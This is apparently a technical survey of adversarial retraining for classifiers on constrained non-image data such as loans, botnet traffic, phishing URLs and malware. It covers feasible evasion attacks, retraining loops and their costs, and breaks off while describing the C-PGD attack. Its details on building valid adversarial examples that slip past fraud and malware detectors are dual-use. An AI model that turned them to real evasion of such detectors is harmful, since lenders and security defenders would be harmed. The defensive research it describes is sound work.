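# Adversarial retraining for models on constrained, non-image data: how it works, how its gains are measured, and where it stops

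## Constrained data and attacks that must stay valid

Adversarial retraining is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. A developer attacks the trained classifier, adds the altered inputs it misclassifies to the training data with their correct labels, and trains the model again. Most research on such attacks has used images, but people have strong financial or criminal reasons to fool classifiers of loan applications, network traffic, web addresses and program files. Neither attackers nor developers can alter these inputs freely, because a careless change usually produces an input that could not exist.

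A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, its features, and returns a class, such as "will repay" or "will default". Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier returns the wrong class, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. Poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data or the model itself, are a separate subject. Adversarial examples became famous in image recognition, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates demonstrations against linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found adversarial examples by gradient optimisation, which computes the small change to each feature that moves the score fastest.

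Without a limit on the size of the change, the definition would include swapping a bad borrower's file for a good borrower's, since that also changes the model's answer. Researchers therefore set an attack budget, written ε, which is the largest change they allow under a stated distance. The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single feature. Interpreting a budget requires knowing how the features are scaled. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, two records with 47 features are never farther apart than √47, about 6.86, in L2 distance. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) used an L2 budget of 0.2 on loan records of this kind and 4 on network traffic with 756 features. Search effort is counted separately, in steps or queries to the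 model.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send it inputs and read its outputs, which may be scores or only final classes. NIST places a range of grey-box attackers in between, including one who knows how the features are computed from the raw data. This assumption matters in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare. Researchers test white-box attacks to learn how the model performs in the worst case, even though an ordinary loan applicant doesn't have a bank's model parameters.

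When data are constrained, it also matters how well the attacker knows the rules that a genuine record obeys. Simonetto and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all of them. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a robustness benchmark for neural networks on tabular data, describes a harder case for the attacker, in which the lender computes extra features that the applicant never sees and a monitoring system quarantines any record whose features contradict one another.

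### Why a small change can break a record

When an attack slightly changes an image's pixel values, the result is still a picture, and a person still sees the same thing in it. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) explains that limiting the distance between the original and altered images both preserves the class a human would assign and keeps the input from becoming noise.

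Attacks from image research normally produce invalid records when applied unchanged to loan data. In a loan record, one column is a count of open accounts, another is a code for the loan's purpose, and a third is calculated from other columns. Adding 0.03 to each could produce 4.03 open accounts, a purpose code that doesn't exist, and a calculated value that no longer matches its formula. A system that checks its inputs would reject this record before the classifier runs. Simonetto and colleagues ran projected gradient descent, the standard gradient attack, on a neural network for loan records. It fooled the network on 22.20% of them, but none of the altered records was valid.

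The original label is also less certain to remain correct after an alteration than it is with images. Small pixel changes do not turn a cat into a dog, but lowering a borrower's monthly payment may make the loan more likely to be repaid. A developer who adds the altered record to the training set with its old label is assuming that the change did not affect whether the borrower would repay. Keeping the old label is safer for malware, provided that the altered program still does its damage.

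### The kinds of constraint

A domain constraint is a rule that every genuine input obeys. The simplest constraints are ranges, such as an interest rate that can't be negative or a network packet that has a maximum size. Others concern data types. The number of accounts must be a whole number, and a category must be one of a fixed list of codes. Developers usually feed categories to a model in one-hot form, with one column per category, a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. A gradient attack treats those columns as ordinary numbers, so it easily produces invalid mixtures such as 0.6 of one category and 0.4 of another.

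Relations tie several features together. Some are linear, such as the rule that a hostname cannot be longer than the web address containing it. Others are non-linear, such as a rule that the ratio of two features may not exceed a third feature, or the formula for a loan instalment.

A feature is mutable if the attacker can change it and immutable otherwise. Immutability is separate from validity. A loan record with a better credit-bureau history is valid, but the applicant cannot edit the bureau's files. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, therefore treats the validity of the record and the capability of the attacker separately. In its loan data, a borrower may influence the stated income and the amount, purpose and term of the loan, while bureau records and the lender's internal fields stay fixed. In this report, an example is feasible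 if it satisfies every constraint that someone has written down and differs from the original only in mutable features.

Simonetto and colleagues devised a small language for writing constraints so that one attack could work across domains. A numerical expression in this language can be a constant, a feature f of the altered record, the value $x_i$ that the i-th feature had in the original record, or the sum, difference, product or quotient of two expressions. A basic constraint either compares two expressions, using <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >, or requires a feature to take one of a finite list of values. For example, the ratio rule above is written $f_1/f_2 \leq f_3$. Constraints can be joined with "and" or "or".

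This language can also express a one-hot rule, by requiring that each column lie in {0, 1} and that the columns sum to 1. "If the address contains 'http', it contains a slash" becomes "the count of 'http' is zero, or the count of slashes is above zero". Because the language includes the original value $x_i$, it can express immutability as $f = x_i$, and it can use $f \geq x_i$ for a feature that an attacker can raise but not lower. Writing the constraints down is mostly clerical work. The software library TabularBench keeps a file that lists each feature's type, minimum, maximum and mutability, and a user writes the relations as short lines of Python.

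Write Ω for the whole set of constraints and $\mathcal{X}_\Omega$ for the feasible set, the records that satisfy all of them. Given a classifier H and a record x with correct class y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

$$H(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \leq \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in \mathcal{X}_\Omega .$$

The subscript p specifies which distance is used. Some papers instead look for the smallest change that causes misclassification while staying inside the feasible set. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) does this with the L2 distance.

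The original record came from a real object, so a search that starts from it begins inside the feasible set. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues also start their gradient attack from a random point within the budget, which may already break a rule. The shape of the feasible set makes it difficult to stay inside or get back in. Linear inequalities alone leave a solid region with flat sides, in which an attacker has room to move. An equation confines the record to a surface, and almost any step in a random direction leaves it. One-hot columns break the set into disconnected pieces, with no path of small steps from one category to the next. The main families of attack algorithm differ largely in how they handle these difficulties.

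### One loan, worked through

In the Lending Club data, four features obey the usual repayment formula. With loan amount L, monthly interest rate R, term T in months and instalment I,

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, $(1.01)^{36}$ is about 1.4308, so the monthly instalment is 100 × 1.4308 / 0.4308, or about 332.14.

Suppose an attacker finds that the classifier scores 60-month loans more favourably, and so changes the term to 60 months and nothing else. Each of the four numbers is still within its range, but the record is infeasible because $(1.01)^{60}$ is about 1.8167 and the formula now gives an instalment of about 222.44. Anyone who recomputes the instalment will notice the mismatch.

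Setting the instalment to 222.44 is one repair. Another is to raise the amount to about 14,930, which an instalment of 332.14 pays off over 60 months at 1% a month. A third is to raise the rate to about 2.6% a month. Which of these the attacker can use depends on mutability: an applicant chooses how much to borrow, while the lender sets the rate. The applicant never enters the instalment, but it changes whenever the amount or the term does, so a mutability list that froze it would rule out an ordinary request for a longer loan.

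If the term occupies two one-hot columns, moving from 36 to 60 months changes both by 1, an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. That is about seven times the budget of 0.2 mentioned above. A small L2 budget on 0-to-1 features therefore makes every one-hot category effectively immutable, even if it is listed as mutable.

### Feasible records and real objects

With the instalment at 222.44, the record satisfies the formula, but it may still not describe a loan that anyone could obtain. The lender may charge a higher rate for 60 months than for 36, or may not offer this borrower the longer term, and the constraint set contains no rule about either. An example is realisable when an actual object corresponds to it, such as a real application, a working program, or traffic that a machine could send.

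The two notions coincide only when the written rules are complete. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) state in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* that every record in the feasible set may occur in reality if Ω translates all the constraints of the domain exactly. Whoever writes Ω can leave out a rule, which admits impossible records, or set a range too tightly. Simonetto and colleagues took the ranges for the loan data from the smallest and largest values in the training set, so a genuine applicant with a higher income than anyone in that set would count as infeasible.

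The gap is wider for programs and web addresses, because the classifier works only on a vector of numbers computed from the object. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains the real objects, from the feature space, which contains their vectors. A feature mapping φ takes an object z to its vector x = φ(z).

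Computing φ is routine, but recovering an object from its features is generally not possible. Consider a phishing detector whose features are the length of an address, the length of its hostname and counts of certain characters. Many addresses can share one vector, since counts do not record the order of the characters. Other vectors match no address, such as one that gives a hostname of 30 characters in an address of 20. So an attacker who has found a promising vector may have many candidate objects or none. The gradient does not help much either, because counts change only in whole numbers. Images mostly avoid this problem because the pixels are both the object and the features. Even where a network computes further features internally, an attacker can carry the gradient back through them to the pixels.

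Program files combine all these difficulties. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading and hardening malware detectors, points out that extracting features from programs is often lossy, and that the mapping from program to features is neither invertible nor differentiable. An attacker must therefore edit the program and check how the features change. The easiest edits are additions. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), bloating a file with useless sections or system calls can modify almost any feature that static analysis (examining a program without running it) collects.

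Edits also bring company. To add one system call, a programmer has to supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on, and each of those may switch on features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If T is the sequence of edits, δ the change the attacker wanted and η the side effects, then

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta .$$

The attacker doesn't choose η for its effect on the classifier, so it may help the attack or ruin it. The attacker must also be able to make the edits, and the edits must survive preprocessing such as the removal of dead code. The edited program must keep its original behaviour and look plausible to an analyst.

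The same paper proves that a successful attack in the feature space, under the constraints that reality imposes there, is necessary for an attack on the real object. It is not sufficient, so finding one does not by itself show that a real attack exists. It becomes sufficient if the attacker also knows edits that can produce every allowed change of features exactly, which is close to true for images and rarely true for software. If a complete search of the feature space finds no attack, then no real attack exists, as long as Ω is no stricter than the real constraints.

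Loan data are closer to images in this respect. Many features are copied more or less directly from the application, so an attacker can write an application that matches a given feature vector. The obstacle is making its statements pass the lender's checks.

### The recurring datasets

Much of the experimental work uses five public datasets. The sizes below come from *Tabular Bench* by Simonetto and colleagues. The constraint counts include relations between features but not simple ranges.

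| Dataset | What a record describes | Records | Features | Relation constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | a loan | 1,220,092 | 28 or 47 | 9 or 10 |
| CTU-13 | network traffic, ordinary or botnet | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| URL | a web address, legitimate or phishing | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| WiDS | a patient in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 or 30 |
| Malware | a Windows program file | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |

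Where two numbers appear, the first is from the summary table of the benchmark paper and the second from its appendix.

CTU-13 contains traffic from a university campus, aggregated by network port. Fewer than 1% of its records come from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. An attacker may change 432 of the 756 features, but cannot reduce the number of connections and must respect limits such as a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes. The URL data are much simpler, with equal numbers of legitimate and phishing addresses. Half of their 14 relations are linear and half are if-then rules. The malware set uses features of Windows executables (PE files), such as the libraries and functions that a program imports. One of its seven relations links the total number of imports to the individual import flags, so a single relation can involve many columns. WiDS comes from a 2020 data-science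 competition on patient survival. Attackers have little obvious reason to alter a patient's measurements to mislead a survival model, so WiDS is best treated as a test of method.

Every record in LCLD is a loan that the US lending platform Lending Club accepted. The label marks whether the borrower repaid the loan or the lender charged it off as a loss, which happened in 20% of cases. A successful attack makes a charged-off loan look like a repaid one. LCLD needs the most care because papers often wrongly describe its two classes as accepted and rejected credit requests.

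The name also covers several different datasets. The public file has 151 columns, some of which record facts from after the loan was granted. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions include such columns, which leak the outcome and make prediction trivial. Their version keeps 47 features, 19 of them immutable, with three linear and seven non-linear relations. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reuses that version, but the summary table in *Tabular Bench* lists 28 features and nine relations. Zeng and colleagues start from 1,340,968 loans and 63 columns, which become 188 after one-hot encoding, and run their experiments on a 10% sample. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) takes nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans from another public upload. It also uses 28 features, but they may not be the same ones as in *Tabular Bench*.

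These choices change both what an attacker can reach and what the budget means. Zeng and colleagues rescale each numerical feature by its spread in the data and allow an L∞ change of 0.1, while Simonetto and colleagues scale features to between 0 and 1 and allow an L2 change of 0.2. Two robustness scores reported for "LCLD" may therefore reflect differences in the loans, the columns, the rules and the size of the permitted change, as well as in the defences.

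## How adversarial retraining works

Let D be the training set, a list of records x with their correct classes y. As Dyrmishi and colleagues define it, adversarial retraining consists of one attack on D and one more round of training. Other researchers repeat the attack, which adds a last step to the algorithm:

1. Train a classifier on D in the usual way.
2. Attack this classifier, starting from records in D and staying within the attack budget.
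3. Give each altered record the label of the record it came from. These records form the adversarial set $D_a$.
4. Train the classifier again on the union $D \cup D_a$.
5. Optionally, attack the new classifier, add the results to $D_a$ and go back to step 4.

The developer doesn't have to modify the learning algorithm, so the same procedure works for a neural network, a linear model or a random forest. Some developers keep everything the attack produces, and others keep only the records that fooled the classifier. Step 4 can continue from the existing model instead of starting from scratch. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), which credits the method to Szegedy and colleagues, trains the existing network further with the altered malware as extra malicious samples.

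Papers also use different names for these methods. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) harden security classifiers by generating altered records once and refitting the model. They call this adversarial training, but it is retraining under the definitions used here.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier with two standardised features, which may be negative, returns class +1 when the score $2x_1 + x_2$ is positive and −1 otherwise. The record (0.4, 0.2) belongs to class +1 and scores 1.0. An attacker who may change each feature by at most 0.4 can lower both by that amount. The change in $x_1$ takes 0.8 off the score and the change in $x_2$ takes off another 0.4, so the score falls to −0.2 and the classifier gets the record wrong.

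Domain constraints limit the changes an attacker can make. If $x_1$ is immutable, the attacker can only lower $x_2$, and the score falls no further than 0.6. If instead the two features must keep a constant sum, every reduction in $x_1$ forces an equal increase in $x_2$. That increase cancels half of the drop in score, so the lowest score is again 0.6 and the record is safe under either constraint.

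The calculation generalises to any linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Each mutable feature contributes separately to the score, so the attacker moves each one by the full budget ε in whichever direction hurts. With y equal to +1 or −1 and M the set of mutable features,

$$\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta) \;=\; y\,f(x) \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_{j \in M} |w_j| .$$

The attack reduces the classifier's margin by the budget $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights on mutable features. In the example, the reduction is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 when both features are mutable and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 when only $x_2$ is. A relation between features changes the formula. If the two features must keep a constant sum, for instance, the reduction is $\varepsilon\,|w_1 - w_2|$.

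Training on worst-case records therefore penalises large weights on features that the attacker can change. Statisticians often penalise the sum of absolute weights to keep a model simple. In adversarial training, however, the penalty is inside the loss, so it has little effect on records that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin.

The formula also shows that hardening a model against impossible changes can cancel the benefit of a useful feature. Suppose $x_1$ comes from a credit bureau and the applicant can't edit it, but the developer lets the training attack change both features. Each unit of weight on $x_1$ adds 0.4 to our record's score, and the simulated attack can subtract the same 0.4. Training on this record then doesn't favor using $x_1$, even though it is the only feature a real attacker can't change.

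No choice of weights can protect the record from this attack, because the attacker can move it to (0, 0), where the weights have no effect on the score. The developer can only add a constant to every score. A constant of 0.3 raises the worst case from −0.2 to 0.1, but it also raises a genuine negative from −0.25 to 0.05, so the classifier now gets it wrong. The change adds an error on ordinary data, even though the original weights were already safe against every feasible attack.

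Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, measured a loss of this kind in a linear detector of Android malware. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught. The score fell from 86.1% to 72.6% when they hardened the detector with unrealistic examples, but only to 85.1% when they used realisable ones.

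### Why a fixed set of examples is not enough

The attack on the original classifier produced the record (0, −0.2), which enters $D_a$ with the label +1. Suppose retraining changes the weights from (2, 1) to (2, −1). The new classifier gets both records right, scoring the original at 0.6 and the added one at 0.2. But its weak direction has changed, and an attacker who lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ can reach (0, 0.6), which scores −0.6. This new attack does more damage than the old one did, yet a test on the old adversarial examples would show no errors.

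Whether training would reach those weights depends on the rest of the data, but $D_a$ does not rule them out. The examples in a fixed set show where the model was weak before retraining changed it.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the attack. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) presents a systematic procedure for this, called RAD. After each round of training, RAD attacks the new classifier starting from every malicious record, adds any new examples to the training set and trains again, keeping all the earlier examples. It stops when the attack produces only examples already in the training set, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in the paper's experiments.

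They also prove a guarantee about the final model. When the loop ends, the training set contains the attack's best response to the final classifier for every malicious record, along with the benign records, the unaltered malicious records and the altered records from earlier rounds. Losses are never negative, so the total loss on this set is at least as large as the loss the classifier would have if every malicious record were replaced by its attacked version. Minimising the training loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss under attack.

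The guarantee covers only the attack used in the loop, on the training data, so it doesn't hold against an attacker with a better search method. For many models, finding the best evasion is computationally intractable. Li and colleagues partly address this with a simple search that improves one randomly chosen feature at a time and restarts from many random points. They prove a weaker, probabilistic version of the bound that allows for the chance that the search misses the best evasion. The proof also requires that the developer only add examples, so it fails if the developer removes or reweights some of them to restore the original balance of classes.

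The retraining loop, RAD, worked well on a spam filter with 2,000 word-frequency features. After retraining, the performance of logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a neural network hardly depended on how easily the spammer could change a message. An earlier method that solved the same problem exactly could not handle more than about 30 features. On a 30-feature version of the data, RAD performed nearly as well as the exact method and ran much faster.

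### Adversarial training and fine-tuning

Adversarial training takes repetition further and attacks the model while it is still learning. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\, L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change δ that raises the current model's loss the most. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over the training data, and the outer minimum chooses the parameters that make the average as small as possible. For constrained data, S should contain only changes that stay within the budget and leave the record feasible. The linear example is a rare case where a formula solves the inner problem.

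For a neural network, the developer takes a small batch of records, runs a few attack steps on them against the current parameters, takes one training step on the altered batch, and repeats with the next batch. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) cite Danskin's theorem to justify this. By this theorem, if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, the gradient computed at the attacked record gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Real attacks find only approximate maxima, and the support for using those is empirical.

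Fresh examples solve the problem of the fixed set, but ordinary adversarial training discards each example after using it. Bostani and colleagues suggest that a linear model, which has little room to adapt, may lose earlier adjustments when new examples arrive. RAD avoids this by keeping every example, so its training set keeps growing.

Adversarial fine-tuning is a compromise that takes less computation. The developer first trains the model for e′ epochs (passes over the data) on ordinary data, then for e″ epochs on adversarial examples only. Like some versions of retraining, it continues from a model that has already learned the task. But it generates adversarial examples against the model's changing parameters throughout the last e″ epochs, whereas retraining uses a set fixed beforehand.

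### Why tree ensembles are different

Banks and security firms often use random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is below 40,000, and returns a fixed number at the end of each path. The model's score is therefore flat almost everywhere and jumps at the thresholds, so a gradient attack has no slope to follow. The trees also have no smoothly adjustable parameters, so a developer can't alternate between small attack steps and small training steps.

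Retraining suits tree models because it needs only a query-based attack and a second run of the usual tree-building software. However, the attack has to fit the model. Rajhans and Khawarev tried ZOO, which estimates a gradient by nudging one feature at a time, on boosted trees that detect phishing. Averaged over budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, the model's accuracy was 0.980, almost the same as without an attack. Most of the nudges didn't change the model's output, so the estimated gradient was zero. Under Square Attack, a random search guided by the model's scores, average accuracy was 0.362. Retraining on ZOO's output would therefore have done very little to make this model more robust.

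They then used Square Attack to generate altered records equal to a quarter of the training set, and retrained the models with them. Average accuracy under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755 for the boosted trees, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary data. For a random forest on the same data, average accuracy under attack fell from 0.769 to 0.720, which they think happened because a budget of 0.3 was too aggressive for a model that was already fairly robust. None of their attacks enforced domain constraints, so these numbers measure robustness to arbitrary changes to the features.

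Boosting allows something close to adversarial training because it builds the model one tree at a time. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, attacked the current ensemble before adding each new tree, then fitted that tree to the original records plus the new adversarial examples. Over 1,000 rounds, they used more than 11 million adversarial examples, but the training set never exceeded 24,000 records. They tested the model on handwritten digits and limited the number of pixels an attack could change. The model became much harder to fool under this limit, but easier to fool than the original when they measured the change by any of three other distances.

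A developer willing to modify the tree-building algorithm can do without adversarial examples. The algorithm normally chooses each threshold by how well it separates the classes. If an attacker can move a feature by ε, every record within ε of the threshold could end up on either side. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) proposes judging each threshold by its worst case. Finding the exact worst case for boosted trees is intractable, so the method compares four possibilities: no record moves, all the movable records go left, all of them go right, or they swap sides.

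Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared several methods of this type in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. On a fraud dataset, an ordinary random forest had a clean accuracy (on unaltered records) of 0.77 and a robust accuracy (under attack) of 0.10. A forest built with GROOT, one of the robust splitting rules, scored 0.77 and 0.76. Such a small gap calls for some caution, because a model that puts every record in the majority class would have no gap either. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their ordinary boosted trees tended toward this behavior.

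### The settings that matter

The term "adversarial retraining" leaves most of the method unspecified. The choice of attack probably matters most. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, the gains were large when the test attack belonged to the same family as the training attack. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, a coarse corruption that ignores the gradient, helped less than training on gradient attacks, and the resulting robustness transferred less well to other attacks. On constrained data, the developer must also decide whether the attack has to respect the constraints.

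The training budget does not have to match the budget the developer expects an attacker to have. A small training budget may leave the model exposed to larger changes, while a large one can produce records that look like genuine members of the other class. Gerlach and colleagues treated the training budget as a setting to tune, separate from the test budget.

Papers define the share of adversarial examples in different ways. Rajhans and Khawarev's 25% is relative to the original training set, so adversarial examples make up a fifth of the combined set. Bostani and colleagues specify the percentage of malware samples available for the attack in each epoch. The 2016 malware work found that too few adversarial examples can leave a network as vulnerable as before, and warned that too many can weaken it.

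In security, someone who writes a harmless program usually has no reason to make it look malicious, so developers normally alter only malicious records. In the loan data, the equivalent is altering charged-off loans until they look like repaid ones. Adding altered records from only one class changes the class balance. If half of the records are malicious and the developer adds one altered copy of each malicious record, two-thirds of the new training set is malicious, and the classifier will tend to raise more false alarms. The developer can adjust the decision threshold afterwards, or reweight the records and give up the guarantee that Li and colleagues proved.

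The linear example shows why the number of retraining rounds matters. A single round takes the least compute but leaves the model most exposed to a new attack.

### Features that are only 0 or 1

Many malware detectors take as input a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a program uses a particular function of the operating system. A gradient attack might compute an increase of 0.02 for one of them, but a program either uses the function or doesn't, so the attack has to convert small steps into flips between yes and no.

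Al-Dujaili and colleagues brought the min-max objective to this kind of data in 2018. They described Windows programs by 22,761 features, one for each system function that occurred in their collection. The attacker could change a 0 to a 1 but never the reverse, because removing a function might break the malware. Even so, a program that uses 100 of the functions has $2^{22{,}661}$ permitted variants, far too many to enumerate. They tried four ways of searching them:

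- Fixed rounding takes 50 gradient steps of 0.02 as if the features were continuous, then rounds every feature at the same threshold. Fifty steps are just enough to carry a feature from 0 to 1.
- Random rounding takes the same steps but draws a separate random threshold for each feature.
- The many-bit method flips, at each step, every feature whose slope is at least as large as it would be if the gradient were spread evenly over all the features.
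- The one-bit method flips only the feature with the steepest slope at each step.

The rounding methods restore any original feature that rounding turned off. All four methods return the original program if no variant has a higher loss.

During training, each batch contained altered malware and unaltered benign programs. Al-Dujaili and colleagues then tested every model against every attack, including an earlier one by Grosse and colleagues that was not used to train any of these models. The table gives the percentage of malware that escaped detection.

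| Trained against | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Many-bit | One-bit | Grosse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| fixed rounding | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| random rounding | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| many-bit | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| one-bit | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

Every hardened model resisted the attack it was trained on. Against other attacks, the one-bit model was almost as weak as the undefended model, so fresh examples at every step don't help much if they all come from a narrow attack. Random rounding did best, which Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute to variety. That model was trained on about four times as many distinct malware vectors as the undefended one. It also falsely flagged more benign programs, 11.8% compared with 8.2%, presumably because altered malware looks more like harmless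 software.

A more recent version comes from Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, an Android malware detector that won a robustness competition that year. Their data have 1,461,078 binary features. They adapt a fast training scheme by Shafahi and colleagues that uses each batch m times in a row, and they divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of training steps the same. The change δ has an entry of −1, 0 or 1 for each feature, and carries over from one repetition to the next. Each repetition works as follows:

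1. Add δ to the records, cut off anything below 0 or above 1, and update the network on the result.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for each feature and keep only its sign.
3. Select up to k features, either at random or by the steepest slope, leaving out changes that would break the app, such as removing a permission it needs.
4. Add the signs of the selected features to δ. If δ now changes more than k features, reset randomly chosen ones to 0.
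5. Limit every entry of δ to the range from −1 to 1, so that a later step can still reverse it.

The cap k replaces the budget ε. Selecting by steepest slope gave the most robust networks, and one setting almost tripled the share of malware detected when an attacker could change 100 features. But k and m interact, and with a cap of 75 or 100 and ten repetitions, detection of unaltered malware could fall below 50%, probably because the altered records no longer resembled real apps.

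### What it costs

One round of retraining requires two ordinary training runs, the second on a somewhat larger dataset, plus one attack on the training data. RAD adds a training run and an attack for each further round. Adversarial training of a neural network takes on average 8 to 10 times as much computation as normal training, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues. Most of the extra computation comes from the attack, since each attack step needs its own pass through the network. With fine-tuning, the extra computation is proportional to the share of epochs that are adversarial. If an adversarial epoch takes ten times as much computation as an ordinary one, 90 ordinary epochs and 10 adversarial ones take 1.9 times as much as 100 ordinary epochs.

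These ratios are for a fast gradient attack, but attacks that produce realistic examples can be thousands of times slower. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 0.002 seconds per malware example with projected gradient descent and 45.3 seconds with AIMED, an attack that edits the program files themselves. At that speed, one computer would take a little over five days to attack 10,000 files once. A developer could accept that for a single round of retraining, but repeating it in each of 50 epochs would take almost nine months.

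Bostani and colleagues had the same problem with Android apps, where realistic attacks took more than 200 seconds per example. They worked out in advance which features each possible edit would change, then searched among those changes without editing any apps. This reduced the time to about one second, but training a neural network against one of these attacks could still take around 15 hours per epoch.

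Robust trees train quickly by comparison. Across the six datasets of Gerlach and colleagues, a GROOT forest took roughly 2 to 14 times as long to train as an ordinary forest, but never more than a few seconds. The slowest robust boosting method needed 47 minutes on the fraud data, against about two seconds for ordinary boosted trees. For the fast methods, proving how robust the finished forest was took 10 to 100 times as long as training it.

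## Generating feasible adversarial examples for training

Retraining can only correct the weaknesses that its attack finds, so generating feasible examples requires an attack that both fools the classifier and obeys the domain constraints. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is designed only to fool the classifier. At each step it computes the slope of the loss for every feature, moves each mutable feature by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and brings the record back within the budget if the change exceeds it.

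Moving every feature by the same amount soon breaks the relations between them. Suppose one feature is the sum of two others. If all three slopes are positive, a single step raises the total by α but the sum of its parts by 2α, so the two are no longer equal.

In CTU-13, PGD fooled the neural network of Simonetto and colleagues on all 389 botnet records they attacked, but every altered record broke a rule, just as with the loans. They then used Gurobi, a commercial solver for equations and inequalities, to search near each of PGD's outputs for a record that satisfied the constraints. Gurobi always found one for CTU-13, but did so in only 2.43% of cases for LCLD. The original loan is feasible and within the budget, so a solution presumably existed each time. The solver probably failed because of the seven non-linear relations.

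None of the repaired records fooled the network. The solver enforced the constraints and a distance limit but ignored the classifier's score, so a repaired record could cross back to the correct side of the threshold.

The table gives the percentage of attacked records for which each method produced an altered record that satisfied the rules, one that fooled the undefended network, or one that did both. Simonetto and colleagues designed the C-PGD and MoEvA2 attacks.

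| Attack | LCLD: rules | LCLD: fooled | LCLD: both | CTU-13: rules | CTU-13: fooled | CTU-13: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

### Constraints as penalties

C-PGD (constrained PGD) builds the constraints into the quantity that the attack maximises. It turns each constraint into a penalty that is zero when the constraint holds and grows as the record moves further from satisfying it. Here a and b are numerical expressions, and τ is a tiny positive number.

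| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \leq b$ | $\max(0,\; a-b)$ |
| $a < b$ | $\max(0,\; a-b+\tau)$ |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b \rvert$ |
| a is one of $b_1,\dots,b_k$ | the smallest of $\lvert a-b_1\rvert,\dots,\lvert a-b_k\rvert$ |
| $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ | the sum of the two penalties |
| $\omega_1$ or $\omega_2$ | the smaller of the two penalties |

The attack then looks for the change that makes the loss high and the total penalty low:

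$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \leq \varepsilon}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \;-\; \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \text{penalty}(x+\delta,\, \omega).$$

If an attack changes the term of the first section's loan from 36 to 60 months, the record still has an instalment of 332.14, but the formula now gives 222.44, so the penalty is 109.70 before any scaling. Following the penalty's slope downwards moves the record towards all the possible repairs at once, including a shorter term, which would undo the attack.

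Some penalties have several separate low points, so following the slope downhill may lead to the wrong one. This is typical of "or" rules and lists of allowed values. C-PGD therefore follows the slopes of the convex penalties only, which have no such traps, and handles the other constraints with a repair function. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Compute the slope of the loss and subtract the slopes of the convex penalties.
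2. Move each mutable feature by a fixed amount, following the sign of the result.
3. Repair the remaining constraints by resetting features directly.
4. Pull the record back inside the budget.

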